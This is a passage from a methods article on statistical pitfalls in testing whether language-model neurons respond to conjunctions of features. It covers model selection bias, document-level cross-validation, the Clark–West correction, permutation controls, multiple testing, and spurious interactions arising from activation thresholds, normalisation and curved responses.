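All the formulas so far count independent examples, but researchers usually record a language model's neurons on many tokens from each document. Those tokens share a subject, an author and often whole phrases, so the regression tends to make similar errors on them. If each document contributes c tokens, the features are the same throughout a document, and the errors of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of r, then the variance of b3 is larger than the formula implies by a factor of

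1 + (c − 1)r.

Even a weak correlation matters when documents are long. With 100 documents of 100 tokens each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 10,000 tokens then provide only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the calculated one. The expected gain from a useless term is also about six times larger. The problem is smaller for features that change from word to word, because each document then contains tokens both with and without the feature.

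The problem is most serious when all the joint activations come from one document. If the only French legal text in a dataset is a single contract, the regression cannot separate the interaction between "French" and "legal text" from anything else unusual about that contract. The interaction may predict the neuron's activation well on other tokens from the same contract but fail on every other contract. The held-out data therefore have to come from different documents.

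### Choosing the best pair after looking

The expected inflation from a single pair is 0.0006 only if the researcher chose the pair without looking at the activations. Suppose instead that the researcher in the 190-pair example tries every product and keeps the one with the largest gain. If all 190 products are useless, each one's gain is roughly 0.0006 times the square of a standard normal variable, and the largest of 190 such squares is about 9 on average. The selected product therefore raises R² by about 0.005, and its coefficient is about three standard errors from zero. In a report that mentions only this pair, that result would look like strong evidence of an interaction. On new data, including the product lowers R² by about the same amount.

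Keeping several pairs does not help. About one useless term in 20 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so 9 or 10 of the 190 products would pass. Together they would raise R² by about 0.03 on the fitting data, compared with 0.006 for ten pairs chosen in advance. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, discuss an extreme version of this problem. David Freedman showed in 1983 that unrelated variables often appear highly significant when there are about as many variables as data points. Lukacs and colleagues call the error that comes from using the data to choose a single apparently best model "model selection bias".

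The gain a selected pair shows by chance grows with the number of pairs the researcher looked at, including those left out of the final model. If none of the 4,950 pairs of 100 features has a real effect, the best one still gains on average about 15 times as much as a pair chosen in advance. An informal search counts too. If a researcher reads a neuron's top examples, notices that they contain both A and B, and then tests that pair on the same examples, the data have already influenced the choice.

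### What adjusted R² corrects

Adjusted R² is a common correction for the number of terms. For a model with p terms besides the constant, it is

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

Adjusted R² divides the residual error by the number of examples minus the number of coefficients, which compensates for the noise that each coefficient fits. In the 190-pair example, the additive model has an adjusted R² of 1 − 0.6 × 999/979 = 0.388. The interaction model has an average adjusted R² of 1 − 0.484 × 999/789, which is also 0.388. The apparent gain of 0.116 disappears, as it should for a neuron with no interactions.

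But the interaction model's expected R² on new data is 0.225, well below 0.388. Adjusted R² estimates how much variance the terms would explain if the researcher knew their true coefficients, so it does not account for the error from estimating them. Tipton gives an example with real data on the phone use and personality of 620 people. A regression of their sociability on 100 measures of phone use had an adjusted R² of 0.134 and a leave-one-out R² of −0.171. According to Tipton, the measures did contain information about sociability, but least squares could not be expected to predict sociability accurately with so many terms and such uneven leverage. Transforming each measure to reduce its skew raised the leave-one-out R² to 0.004.

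The correlation between predictions and outcomes can hide this failure. In the same regression it was 0.24 on held-out people, because the predictions ranked people fairly sensibly but were far too spread out. Changing the scale of the predictions affects R² but not the correlation. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample R²* that R² on new data depends on how many examples the model was fitted on. A negative held-out interaction gain therefore means that the interaction model predicts worse at that sample size. This can happen even when the interactions are real, if they are small.

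Adjusted R² also does not correct for a search among pairs, because its formula counts only the terms in the final model. Adding one term raises adjusted R² whenever its coefficient is more than one standard error from zero, and about 32% of useless terms meet that condition by chance. About 60 of the 190 useless pairs would therefore raise adjusted R² if the researcher added them one at a time. For the best of these pairs, the correction removes about 0.0006 of a 0.005 gain in R². The correction is too small when tokens come from the same document, because the formula treats n as the number of independent examples. Adjusted R² also cannot show whether a gain comes from one extreme activation.

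### Comparing a gain with what additive data would produce

A researcher can also estimate the inflation by simulation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses. The title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people, and standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions.

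A researcher can estimate how large a gain to expect without any interaction by repeatedly simulating a neuron that only adds the features' effects. For each simulation, the researcher takes the additive model's predictions, adds residuals drawn at random from the real data, and fits both models to the result. In the 190-pair example, the average gain would be about 0.12. The researcher has to repeat any search in every simulated dataset and, if the data come from long documents, draw the residuals in whole documents.

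Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, used both a simulation of this kind and held-out data. They built 100 documents of 48 short sentences each. The language switched between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switched between a house and a field every four. This gave them two timers, the number of sentences since the language last changed and the number since the topic last changed. They analysed the nine combinations in which each timer was 0, 1 or 2. For each of ten pretrained language models, they recorded the internal state in a middle layer at the end of every sentence and averaged it within each combination.

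Zhang and Marin-Llobet then described the nine average states with an additive model, which has a fixed contribution for each value of each timer. On the data used for fitting, the interaction accounted for between 5.2% and 16.8% of the variance among the nine averages, with a mean of 10.1%. In simulated data with exactly additive averages, the interaction's mean share was 5.2%, so additive data would produce about half of the apparent interaction. When they shuffled the timer labels, the share rose to about 50%. Pure noise should give about 50%, because nine averages can differ in eight independent ways, four of which belong to the main effects and four to the interaction.

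For the held-out test, they fitted the additive model and a model with nine separate averages on half of the documents, then used each to predict the averages in the other half. Across the ten language models, the additive model explained an average of 81.0% of the variance and the nine-average model 78.2%. The nine-average model did better in three of the ten, but by no more than 0.7 percentage points. Much of the overall difference came from pythia-1.4b, where the additive model explained 66.4% and the nine-average model 51.1%. Without pythia-1.4b, the average difference falls from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Pythia-1.4b also had the highest interaction share in the additive simulation, 11.2%, so its averages were the noisiest and the extra parameters had the most noise to fit.

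The timers probably interact a little, since the observed interaction share was higher than the simulated one in all ten models. At this sample size, however, including the estimated interaction usually made predictions less accurate. The two halves also shared the same 32 sentences, so the test shows how well the averages carry over to new documents but not to new wording. The result also does not show whether any single neuron detects a conjunction, because a whole layer's state, averaged over many sentences, can be almost additive even if a few neurons respond strongly to one combination of timer values.

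## How to run the held-out comparison

Any held-out comparison, including Zhang and Marin-Llobet's test, measures prediction only across the ways the fitting and scoring examples differ. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise first deciding what will be new when someone uses the model, then splitting the data by that unit. The unit is usually the document for a neuron in a language model, and the game for a network that plays a board game.

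### The procedure

1. Write down the pair of features and the rival models before looking at the activations. The rivals are at least the additive model and the interaction model. A conjunction predicts a positive b3.
2. Sample inputs and count the examples with both features, only A, only B and neither. Count the documents in each group too, since 400 joint tokens from three documents may carry little more information than three examples.
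3. Set aside some whole documents as a test set. Divide the other documents into five or ten parts, called folds, so that all tokens from a document are in the same fold and every fold contains all four groups.
4. Leave out one fold and use the others for training. Scale the features, and choose any pairs or penalties, on the training folds only.
5. Fit both models to the training folds.
6. Score both models on the same examples in the fold left out. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each fold.
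7. On each example, subtract the interaction model's squared error from the additive model's. Report the average difference as a share of the activation's variance, with an interval that treats documents as the independent units.
8. Fix every choice, refit both models on all the folds, and score them once on the test set.

In pseudocode, steps 3 to 8 are:

```
test  = 20% of documents, set aside
folds = remaining documents in 5 parts
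for each fold:
    train = documents in the other 4 folds
    get feature means and scales from train
    choose pairs and penalties within train
    fit additive and interaction models on train
    for each example i in fold:
        d[i] = (y[i] - additive(i))^2 - (y[i] - interaction(i))^2
gain = mean(d) / variance(y)
for each document c:
    S[c] = sum of (d[i] - mean(d)) over its examples
SE = sqrt(sum of S[c]^2) / (n * variance(y))
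refit both models on all folds; score once on test
```

If joint examples are rare, the researcher can search a larger corpus for them or write them. Adding these examples makes the estimate of b3 more precise without changing what b3 measures. It also changes R² and the interaction gain, which depend on how common the features are, so the researcher should report the feature frequencies in the sample along with the gain.

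The results should also include b3, the interaction coefficient, for each training set, because an OR neuron, whose b3 is −1, can have as large a held-out gain as an AND neuron. Even if b3 is positive and the gain replicates, both may come from curvature in the neuron's response to a single graded feature.

### Splitting by document or game

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the danger of splitting by row with a hypothetical study of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings. If the recordings are split without regard to who made them, the model is trained on nine recordings of the person it is tested on. It then scores 100% by recognising people, but only about 50% when it has to diagnose someone new.

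Tokens from one document can have the same effect. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined studies that predict brain recordings from a language model's internal states. Shuffled splits could put neighbouring moments of one passage in both the training and the test data. Keeping neighbouring moments together nearly reversed the ranking of the model's layers. In two experiments, the layers' scores under the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76. With shuffled splits, even a model that had no linguistic information and encoded only the similarity of nearby moments scored very well.

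A leak usually favours the interaction model, whose extra coefficients can fit the peculiarities of a document, over the additive model. The single French legal contract in the earlier example is one such document.

A random split by document can still leave copies of the same text on both sides. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, measured what share of each held-out document's five-word sequences also occurred in the training data. The share was at least 90% for 51 of 2,944 documents. Some were the same newspaper issue under two library identifiers, and others were the same book scanned by two libraries. The paper fixed this by returning every document with a share of 50% or more to the training side and measuring again until none remained.

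Features defined by words need a further check, in which all forms of a word are kept on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories of words from a language model's internal representations. With the forms kept together, 34 categories still became recognisable during the model's training. Accuracy on the remaining category, which had 24 tokens from only 14 words, stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the classifier's earlier success on it came from seeing other forms of the same words.

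Leaks can lower the score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. Splitting the pairs across folds gave an accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, because the closest training example always had the opposite label. Keeping pairs together gave 0.56. Researchers who write matched inputs to fill the four groups, such as one sentence with and without feature B, should therefore keep each matched set in one fold.

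### Choosing pairs inside the training data

If the researcher also uses the left-out folds to choose among the 190 pairs, those folds are no longer held-out data. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) explains this problem for the choice of a penalty. The chosen penalty minimises the error across all folds, so it depends on the same examples that are used to score it.

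Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the model in an inner cross-validation that uses only the training folds, then scoring it on the held-out outer fold. Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as outer folds × (inner folds × candidates + 1). With five folds at each level and 190 candidate pairs, this is 5 × (5 × 190 + 1) = 4,755 fits, which is feasible for small regressions.

The search may select different pairs in different outer folds. The result then measures how well the search finds useful pairs, and doesn't test any one pair. A simpler way to test a particular pair found by searching is to search on one set of documents and run the whole procedure on another.

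The mean and standard deviation used for scaling should also be computed from the training folds only, although leaking them usually does much less harm than leaking the choice of pair. The researcher's memory of the data is a more serious leak. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* notes that developers who have seen all the data can tune a method to it without any formal search. It recommends isolating the test data from the start or running a pre-registered replication, in which the analysis plan is made public before the data are collected. Step 8 therefore uses the test set only once.

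### The paired difference

Some examples are hard for both models, for instance because an unrelated phrase activates the neuron. Subtracting one model's squared error from the other's on each example removes most of this shared variation. If the two sets of squared errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the mean difference is a tenth of what it would be if the models were tested on separate samples of the same size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it makes a test more sensitive without requiring more data.

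The standard error also has to account for similarity between tokens in the same document. The pseudocode uses the formula from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make the standard error larger. In Miller's data from a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, this clustered standard error of the mean score was about three times the ordinary one. With only a handful of documents, the formula tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

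Researchers often report one difference per fold instead. Suppose the interaction model's R² minus the additive model's is +0.012, −0.004, +0.009, −0.011 and +0.001 in five folds. The mean is 0.0014. The standard deviation is 0.0094, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0042.

This standard error treats the five numbers as independent, but any two of the training sets share three quarters of their data, and each fold is also training data for the models scored on the other four. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation score is unbiased for every distribution of data.

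Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose an approximate correction that multiplies the variance of the fold results by 1/5 plus the ratio of test to training examples, here 1/4, instead of by 1/5 alone. The standard error becomes 0.0094 × √0.45 = 0.0063. With five folds, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, from about −0.016 to +0.019. They derived the correction for repeated random splits, so it is only a guide for folds. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) found that, in a related test with one explanatory variable, the correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many.

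The example gives no good evidence that the interaction term improves prediction at this sample size, but it also does not show that the neuron is additive. If the two features account for 20% of the variance and each has a frequency of 0.5, the gain from a perfect AND would be about 0.07, far outside the interval. If each has a frequency of 0.9, the gain would be only about 0.01, well inside it. Whether the result counts against a conjunction therefore depends on the size of the gain that conjunction would produce.

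### What cross-validation estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares with normally distributed errors, a cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model the researcher has fitted. This is because the score depends only on the residuals, while the fitted model's true accuracy depends on its coefficients, which are statistically independent of the residuals for a given set of feature values.

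For an interaction test, the average is usually more relevant, because the researcher wants to know which kind of model predicts better at a given sample size. The test set in step 8 instead evaluates the particular pair of models the researcher has fitted. The interval from the test set is easier to justify, since neither model was trained on any of its documents.

Bates and colleagues also show that the ordinary interval for a cross-validation score can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, because the estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65. They propose estimating the variance directly by repeating the whole cross-validation on many subsets of the data. They call this nested cross-validation too, although they use it to compute an interval,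 not to choose a model. A regression with one product and thousands of documents should be much less affected than their example. They also cite earlier work showing that comparing two models is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either.

### Negative R² and penalties

The interaction gain can be positive even when both models have a negative held-out R². If the additive model scores −0.05 and the interaction model −0.02, the gain is 0.03, but both predict worse than the mean activation, so neither is a usable description of the neuron. A fold in which the neuron is hardly active can also have an extreme R². If the squared errors in that fold sum to 10 and the total variation is 2, R² is −4, which would dominate an average over folds. The pseudocode avoids this by pooling the squared errors from all folds and dividing once by the total variation.

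Penalties reduce the overfitting that causes many negative scores. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them all towards zero. The lasso uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead, which sets some coefficients exactly to zero. λ controls the strength of the penalty, and you can choose it by inner cross-validation.

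The comparison is unfair if only one model has a penalty. With 100 features and a few hundred examples, a ridge penalty can improve predictions considerably even when the neuron is additive, so a penalised interaction model may beat an unpenalised additive model even if its product terms don't help. Using the same λ for both models may also be unfair, since the larger model may need a stronger penalty. One solution is to choose λ separately for each model, using the same inner folds and candidate values. Another is to penalise only the product terms, leaving the main effects unpenalised in both models, so that the interaction model approaches the additive one as λ grows.

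In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) predicted the activations of neurons in a network trained on the board game Othello. They used a lasso on features of the board, and decision trees limited to four successive splits and at least 50 examples in each final group. The trees had consistently higher R², but the gap doesn't measure the contribution of interactions alone, because trees and lassos also limit complexity in different ways.

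Penalties also distort b3. Take a neuron with activation A + B, where the features are independent and each has frequency 0.5. Suppose a ridge regression standardises A, B and AB, and adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error. Even with unlimited data, the regression gives AB a coefficient of about 0.25 in the original units. This happens because AB is correlated with both features, so the penalty is smaller when the three terms share the effect. Centring A and B before multiplying them removes the correlation, and the coefficient on the product is then zero.

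### The handicap of the larger model

When the true interaction is zero, adding interaction terms should, on average, make predictions on held-out data worse. The expected held-out gain for an additive neuron is therefore negative, so a gain near zero is better than expected for such a neuron.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, developed a correction for economic forecasts, and the journal version appeared in 2007. Models are nested when the larger one turns into the smaller if some of its coefficients are zero. Let e be the additive model's error on a held-out example and d the interaction model's prediction minus the additive model's. The interaction model's error is then e − d, and the difference in squared errors is

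e² − (e − d)² = 2ed − d².

If the interaction is zero, d is only estimation noise and is unrelated to e, so 2ed averages about zero, but −d² is never positive. Clark and West add d² back and test whether the average of 2ed is greater than zero. In effect, they test whether the interaction term moves predictions in the direction of the additive model's errors.

Suppose the activation is 1, the additive model predicts 0.6 and the interaction model predicts 0.9. Then e is 0.4 and d is 0.3. The ordinary difference is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, and the adjusted difference is 0.24. If the activation is 0.6 instead and the predictions stay the same, the additive model is exactly right, so the ordinary difference is −0.09 and the adjusted difference is 0. In the 190-pair example, useless terms reduced R² on new data by about 0.15. The average d² there is also about 0.15 times the activation's variance,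 so the adjusted difference is zero on average.

The test is one-sided, and Clark and West use the usual cut-offs from the normal distribution, such as 1.645 standard errors for a 5% test. In their 48 sets of simulations with no real effect, the adjusted test at the 10% level gave false positives in 5% to 10% of cases, with a median of about 8%. The median for the unadjusted test was below 1%, so it would also miss many real effects. Clark and West worked with forecasts fitted to past data, so anyone who applies the test to folds of documents should use clustered standard errors and check the false positive rate on simulated neurons.

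The adjusted difference tests whether the true interaction coefficient is zero, whereas the held-out gain measures whether the fitted model predicts better. An interaction can be real but too poorly estimated to improve predictions. For a real interaction, the adjusted difference averages about twice the gain that the interaction model would have with the true coefficients, so it should not be treated as a corrected gain or reported as an R².

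### Learning curves

Artificial neurons have two advantages over neurons in a brain. The same input gives the same activation, apart from rounding, so the remaining error comes from input properties that the regression omits or represents in the wrong form, not from measurement noise. New inputs are also easy to get, at least if a program can label the features. A researcher who gets a negative gain can therefore add more documents, not just more tokens from the same ones, and check whether the gain stays negative.

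The table shows the expected held-out gain for two invented neurons, each with 20 features and 190 pairs. Main effects explain 39% of the variance for both neurons. Interactions explain another 5% for one neuron and nothing for the other. The figures use the approximation from Rosset and Tibshirani and assume independent examples.

| Examples used for fitting | Additive neuron | Neuron with interactions |
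|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| 5,000 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

At 1,000 examples, the interaction model predicts worse than the additive model for both neurons, so a researcher who stopped there might call both neurons additive. As the number of examples grows, the interaction model's gain for the neuron with interactions becomes positive at about 2,300 examples and approaches 0.05. For the additive neuron, the gain stays negative and approaches zero. Even at 1,000 examples, the Clark–West difference would average about 0.10 for the neuron with interactions and zero for the additive one.

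It helps to plot the gain on the fitting data as well. If this gain falls while the held-out gain rises, the models were overfitting, and the real gain is the level where the two curves meet. If both curves settle at zero, the products do not improve prediction on this kind of data. If the R² of both models settles well below 1, more data of the same kind will not help, and the researcher needs other features or a different form of interaction.

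### Controls with a known answer

A permutation test compares the gain with the gains from many shuffled versions of the data, so its result depends on what the researcher shuffles. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) tested neurons in monkeys' brains for an interaction between the value of an offer and its position. It shuffled each neuron's firing rates 1,000 times, which removes the main effects along with the interaction. This sets the wrong standard for gains in R². In the 190-pair example, an additive neuron gains 0.116 on the fitting data, but shuffled activations would gain about 0.19, because shuffling turns the variation from the main effects into noise that the product terms can fit. A real interaction could then produce a smaller gain than the shuffled data.

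The simulations described earlier keep the main effects because they add randomly drawn residuals to the additive model's predictions. But simple shuffling mixes residuals from different documents and moves extreme activations out of their original groups. In the example where one of four joint examples had an activation of 60, shuffling would nearly always move that value to another group, and the gain on the real data would look highly significant.

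Reversing signs avoids both problems. For each document, the researcher randomly decides whether to multiply all its residuals by −1, then adds the residuals back to the additive predictions. Tokens from the same document keep their similarity, and each group keeps its spread. The extreme activation stays in the joint group, so many altered datasets show about as large a gain as the real one. The same happens if all joint examples come from one document. The method assumes that positive and negative residuals of the same size are about equally likely, which may be a poor approximation for a neuron that is usually at zero.

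As before, if the researcher searched for pairs, they repeat the search in each shuffled dataset. Johnston and colleagues calculate the p-value by adding one to the number of shuffled results larger than the real one, then dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.001.

Researchers can check the procedure by running it on synthetic additive neurons. To make one, they choose b1 and b2, set b3 to zero, and add residuals from a real neuron, reversing the sign of all the residuals in randomly chosen documents. If the procedure is sound, about 10 of 200 such neurons should pass a test at the 5% level. If 25 pass, the likely cause is a leak between the folds or a standard error that is too small.

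Synthetic AND neurons, which have the same kind of residuals plus a known amount of AB, show what the procedure can detect. In the earlier case of two features that are each present in 2% of 10,000 independent examples, a b3 equal to the residual standard deviation is only about two standard errors from zero. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would miss a conjunction of that size about half the time, so failing to find an interaction would be weak evidence against it. With 2,500 examples in each group, the same test would almost never miss it.

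### Testing thousands of neurons

Each layer of Singh and colleagues' Othello network has 2,048 neurons. Even if every neuron were additive, testing one pair of features on each at the 5% level would produce about 102 apparent interactions, and testing 190 pairs on each would produce about 19,000.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. For 2,048 tests, the threshold is 0.000024. A permutation test would need about 41,000 shuffles per neuron to reach a p-value that small. This correction suits a claim about one remarkable neuron, but in a survey it misses many real interactions.

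For a survey, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more useful because it limits the expected share of false findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and reports all neurons up to that rank. If this selects 300 of the 2,048 neurons, the cut-off is about 0.007, and roughly 15 of them may be false findings.

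That guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Neurons in a layer receive the same inputs and often respond to similar things, so one unusual document can produce many apparent interactions. The sign-reversal test can account for this if the researcher reverses the same documents for every neuron, divides each neuron's gain by its standard error, and records the largest result in the layer. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the largest result in additive data. An observed result above the 95th percentile of that distribution is significant for the layer as a whole.

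Since new documents are easy to obtain, a researcher can also screen all the neurons on one set of documents and test only the most promising neurons on a new set. If 60 neurons pass the screening, the Bonferroni threshold for the second test is 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, however many neurons and pairs the screening covered. The reported gains should also come from the new set, because screening favors neurons whose gains on the first set were inflated by chance.

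## Interaction terms that do not show a conjunction

An interaction that replicates on new documents is unlikely to be noise, but it may still not show a conjunction. New documents from the same source usually have the same correlations between features, and the neuron still has the same activation function, so an interaction produced by either will replicate as reliably as one produced by a conjunction.

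### Interactions from the threshold

The activation function can turn a plain sum into an interaction, as it does in the AND gate. The table shows ReLU(A + B − t), a neuron that weights both features by 1, at four values of the threshold t.

| t | Neither | One feature | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

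For a neuron that computes f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − t) on binary features, the interaction contrast f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) depends on the threshold t, even though the input weights stay fixed. The contrast equals t when t is between 0 and 1, and 2 − t when t is between 1 and 2. If t is negative, all four pre-activations are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the contrast is 0. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 both give a contrast of 0.5, but only the neuron with the higher threshold is a strict AND, meaning that it activates only when both features are present.

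Other inputs can also push a neuron across its threshold. Suppose t is 0 and an unrelated feature adds 1 to the pre-activation on half of the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half. The mean activation is then 0.5 with neither of the two tested features, 1 with one and 2 with both. The contrast is 0.5, even though the neuron appeared to only add the two features when the unrelated feature was absent.

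One view is that these interactions are real conjunctions, because an AND gate is a thresholded sum. On this view, the right comparison is the ordinary additive model. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so a neuron with a contrast of zero contributes a fixed amount for A plus a fixed amount for B. A neuron with a positive contrast contributes an extra amount when A and B are both present.

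A stricter view is that a conjunction must beat an additive model placed inside the activation function:

y = g(b0 + b1A + b2B) + e

The AND gate fails this test, since the additive model inside g reproduces it exactly with b0 = −1 and b1 = b2 = 1. Both comparisons are reasonable. The ordinary additive model is useful for studying what a neuron contributes to later layers, while the model inside g is useful for testing whether the features had already interacted before they reached the neuron.

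Activations alone are often not enough for the stricter comparison. Suppose a ReLU neuron's activation is 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with each alone and 3 with both. The joint response is three times the sum of the single ones, yet a model with no interaction term fits all four values if its intercept is b0 = −2 and its feature weights are b1 = b2 = 2.5. ReLU maps every negative pre-activation to 0, so when the activation is 0 with both features absent, b0 can be as negative as needed to fit any joint response at least as large as that sum. When the baseline activation is positive, the comparison can rule out this model. Activations of 1, 2, 2 and 5 require b0, b1 and b2 all to be 1, which predicts 3 for the joint input, so the threshold cannot explain the other 2.

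### Interactions before the activation function

It is better to record the pre-activation and run the same regression on it. For an ungated neuron, the contrast of the pre-activation is

w·(x11 − x10 − x01 + x00),

where x11 is the neuron's list of inputs when both features are present, and so on. The bias cancels, and so does any fixed amount that each feature adds to x. An interaction in the pre-activation must therefore already exist in the neuron's inputs. In a gated neuron, the same argument applies to each of the two weighted sums separately.

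An earlier layer may have computed the conjunction, but normalisation can also produce a nonzero contrast. Many language models normalise x before passing it to a layer, dividing the whole list by a measure of its size. In an invented example, x consists of a constant 1, the value of A and the value of B, and the model divides it by its length, √(1 + A + B). A neuron that adds the second and third numbers then has pre-activations of 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.15, for a contrast of −0.26. A neuron that uses only the constant has pre-activations of 1, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.58, for a contrast of +0.16. Neither neuron's inputs contain a conjunction. The contrasts arise because each feature, when present, increases the length of x and so shrinks the other numbers in the list.

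The activation function can change the sign of the contrast. Pre-activations of −3, 0, 0 and 1 have a contrast of −2, but ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1, a perfect AND with a contrast of 1. It is therefore useful to measure the contrast both before and after the activation function, as the Google DeepMind team did in a language model.

The last explanation is that A and B do not fully describe the input. The regression may fit the wrong curve to a graded feature, or it may omit a feature.

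### A curved response to one feature

Suppose two graded features, x1 and x2, are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the activation is y = x1². The second feature has no effect. A researcher regresses y on x1, x2 and x1x2. By symmetry, y and the product are both uncorrelated with x1 and x2, so the coefficient on the product is its covariance with y divided by its variance. Writing ρ for the correlation,

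- the covariance of x1² and x1x2 is 3ρ − ρ = 2ρ, which is 1
- the variance of x1x2 is 1 + ρ², which is 1.25.

The coefficient is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8. The variance of x1² is 2, so R² is 1²/(1.25 × 2) = 0.4. The additive model has an R² of 0, so the whole 0.4 counts as an interaction gain, and with enough examples the same gain will appear on held-out data. The product improves the prediction because x2 tends to be high when x1 is high, which makes x1x2 correlated with x1².

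An ordinary ReLU is curved enough to cause this. If y = ReLU(x1) with the same two features, the additive model has an R² of 0.73, and adding the product term raises it by 0.09.

Coding the features as high or low does not help. In the squared example, let A and B be 1 when x1 and x2 are above zero. The mean activation is about 1.21 when both are high or both are low, and 0.59 when only one is high. This gives an interaction contrast of about 1.24, even though one of the features has no effect on the activation. Uri Simonsohn discusses a related problem on the blog Data Colada, where a method that divides the data into bins and fits a straight line within each bin is still biased because it misses the curvature inside the bins.

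Simonsohn (2024), in *Interacting With Curves*, argues that few real effects are linear and that ordinary interaction tests are therefore often invalid. In realistic situations, he reports, the rate of false positives can reach 100%, and the fitted model can reliably give effects the wrong sign. His remedy is to use generalised additive models, which estimate the shape of each feature's effect instead of assuming a line. For a neuron, this means comparing

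y = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + e

with the same model plus a term for the pair, where f1 and f2 are smooth curves fitted to the training data. In the squared example, f1 can take the shape of x1², and the product then adds nothing. A feature coded as present or absent needs no curve, because a line can pass through any two points.

Flexible curves work less well when the features are strongly related, because few inputs then show what one feature does without the other. The squares of x1 and x2 leave 36% of the product's variance unexplained when the correlation is 0.5, but only 1% when it is 0.9, so estimating the interaction then takes far more data.

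False interactions can appear even when the features have a low correlation. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) show that they can arise from main effects of any shape when the features are statistically dependent, even if the dependence is not linear, and offer a test that flags such ambiguous cases. In an extreme example, x1 is standard normal and x2 = x1² − 1, which is uncorrelated with x1. If y = x1³, then y equals x1 + x1x2 exactly. Adding the product to the regression raises R² from 0.6 to 1, although y depends on x1 alone. No regression can distinguish a cubic effect of x1 from an interaction here, because x2 is itself a function of x1.

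Researchers also dispute when this kind of result counts as an error. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* objects that Simonsohn did not clearly define the effect he wanted to estimate, and argues that his criticisms fail once that effect and its assumptions are stated. The squared example shows why the definition matters. A small increase in x1 raises y by 2x1 times the increase. Among inputs with a given x2, the average x1 is 0.5x2, so the average effect of x1 is x2. Raising x1 therefore increases y more, on average, in inputs where x2 is high. But someone testing for a conjunction wants to know whether changing x2 while x1 stays fixed would alter the effect of x1, and here it would not.

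### Interactions that depend on the scale

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The four drives therefore show an interaction when measured by travel time but not when measured by speed.

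Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for research on memory. In his hypothetical experiment, people's chance of recalling an item falls faster over time in one condition than in the other. Psychologists want to study memory itself but can only measure recall, so Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Under two of the curves, memory also decays faster in the first condition. Under the third, it decays at the same rate in both conditions, and under the fourth, it decays faster in the second. A researcher who knows only that recall increases with memory can trust an interaction only if the lines on a graph of the four means cross or touch.

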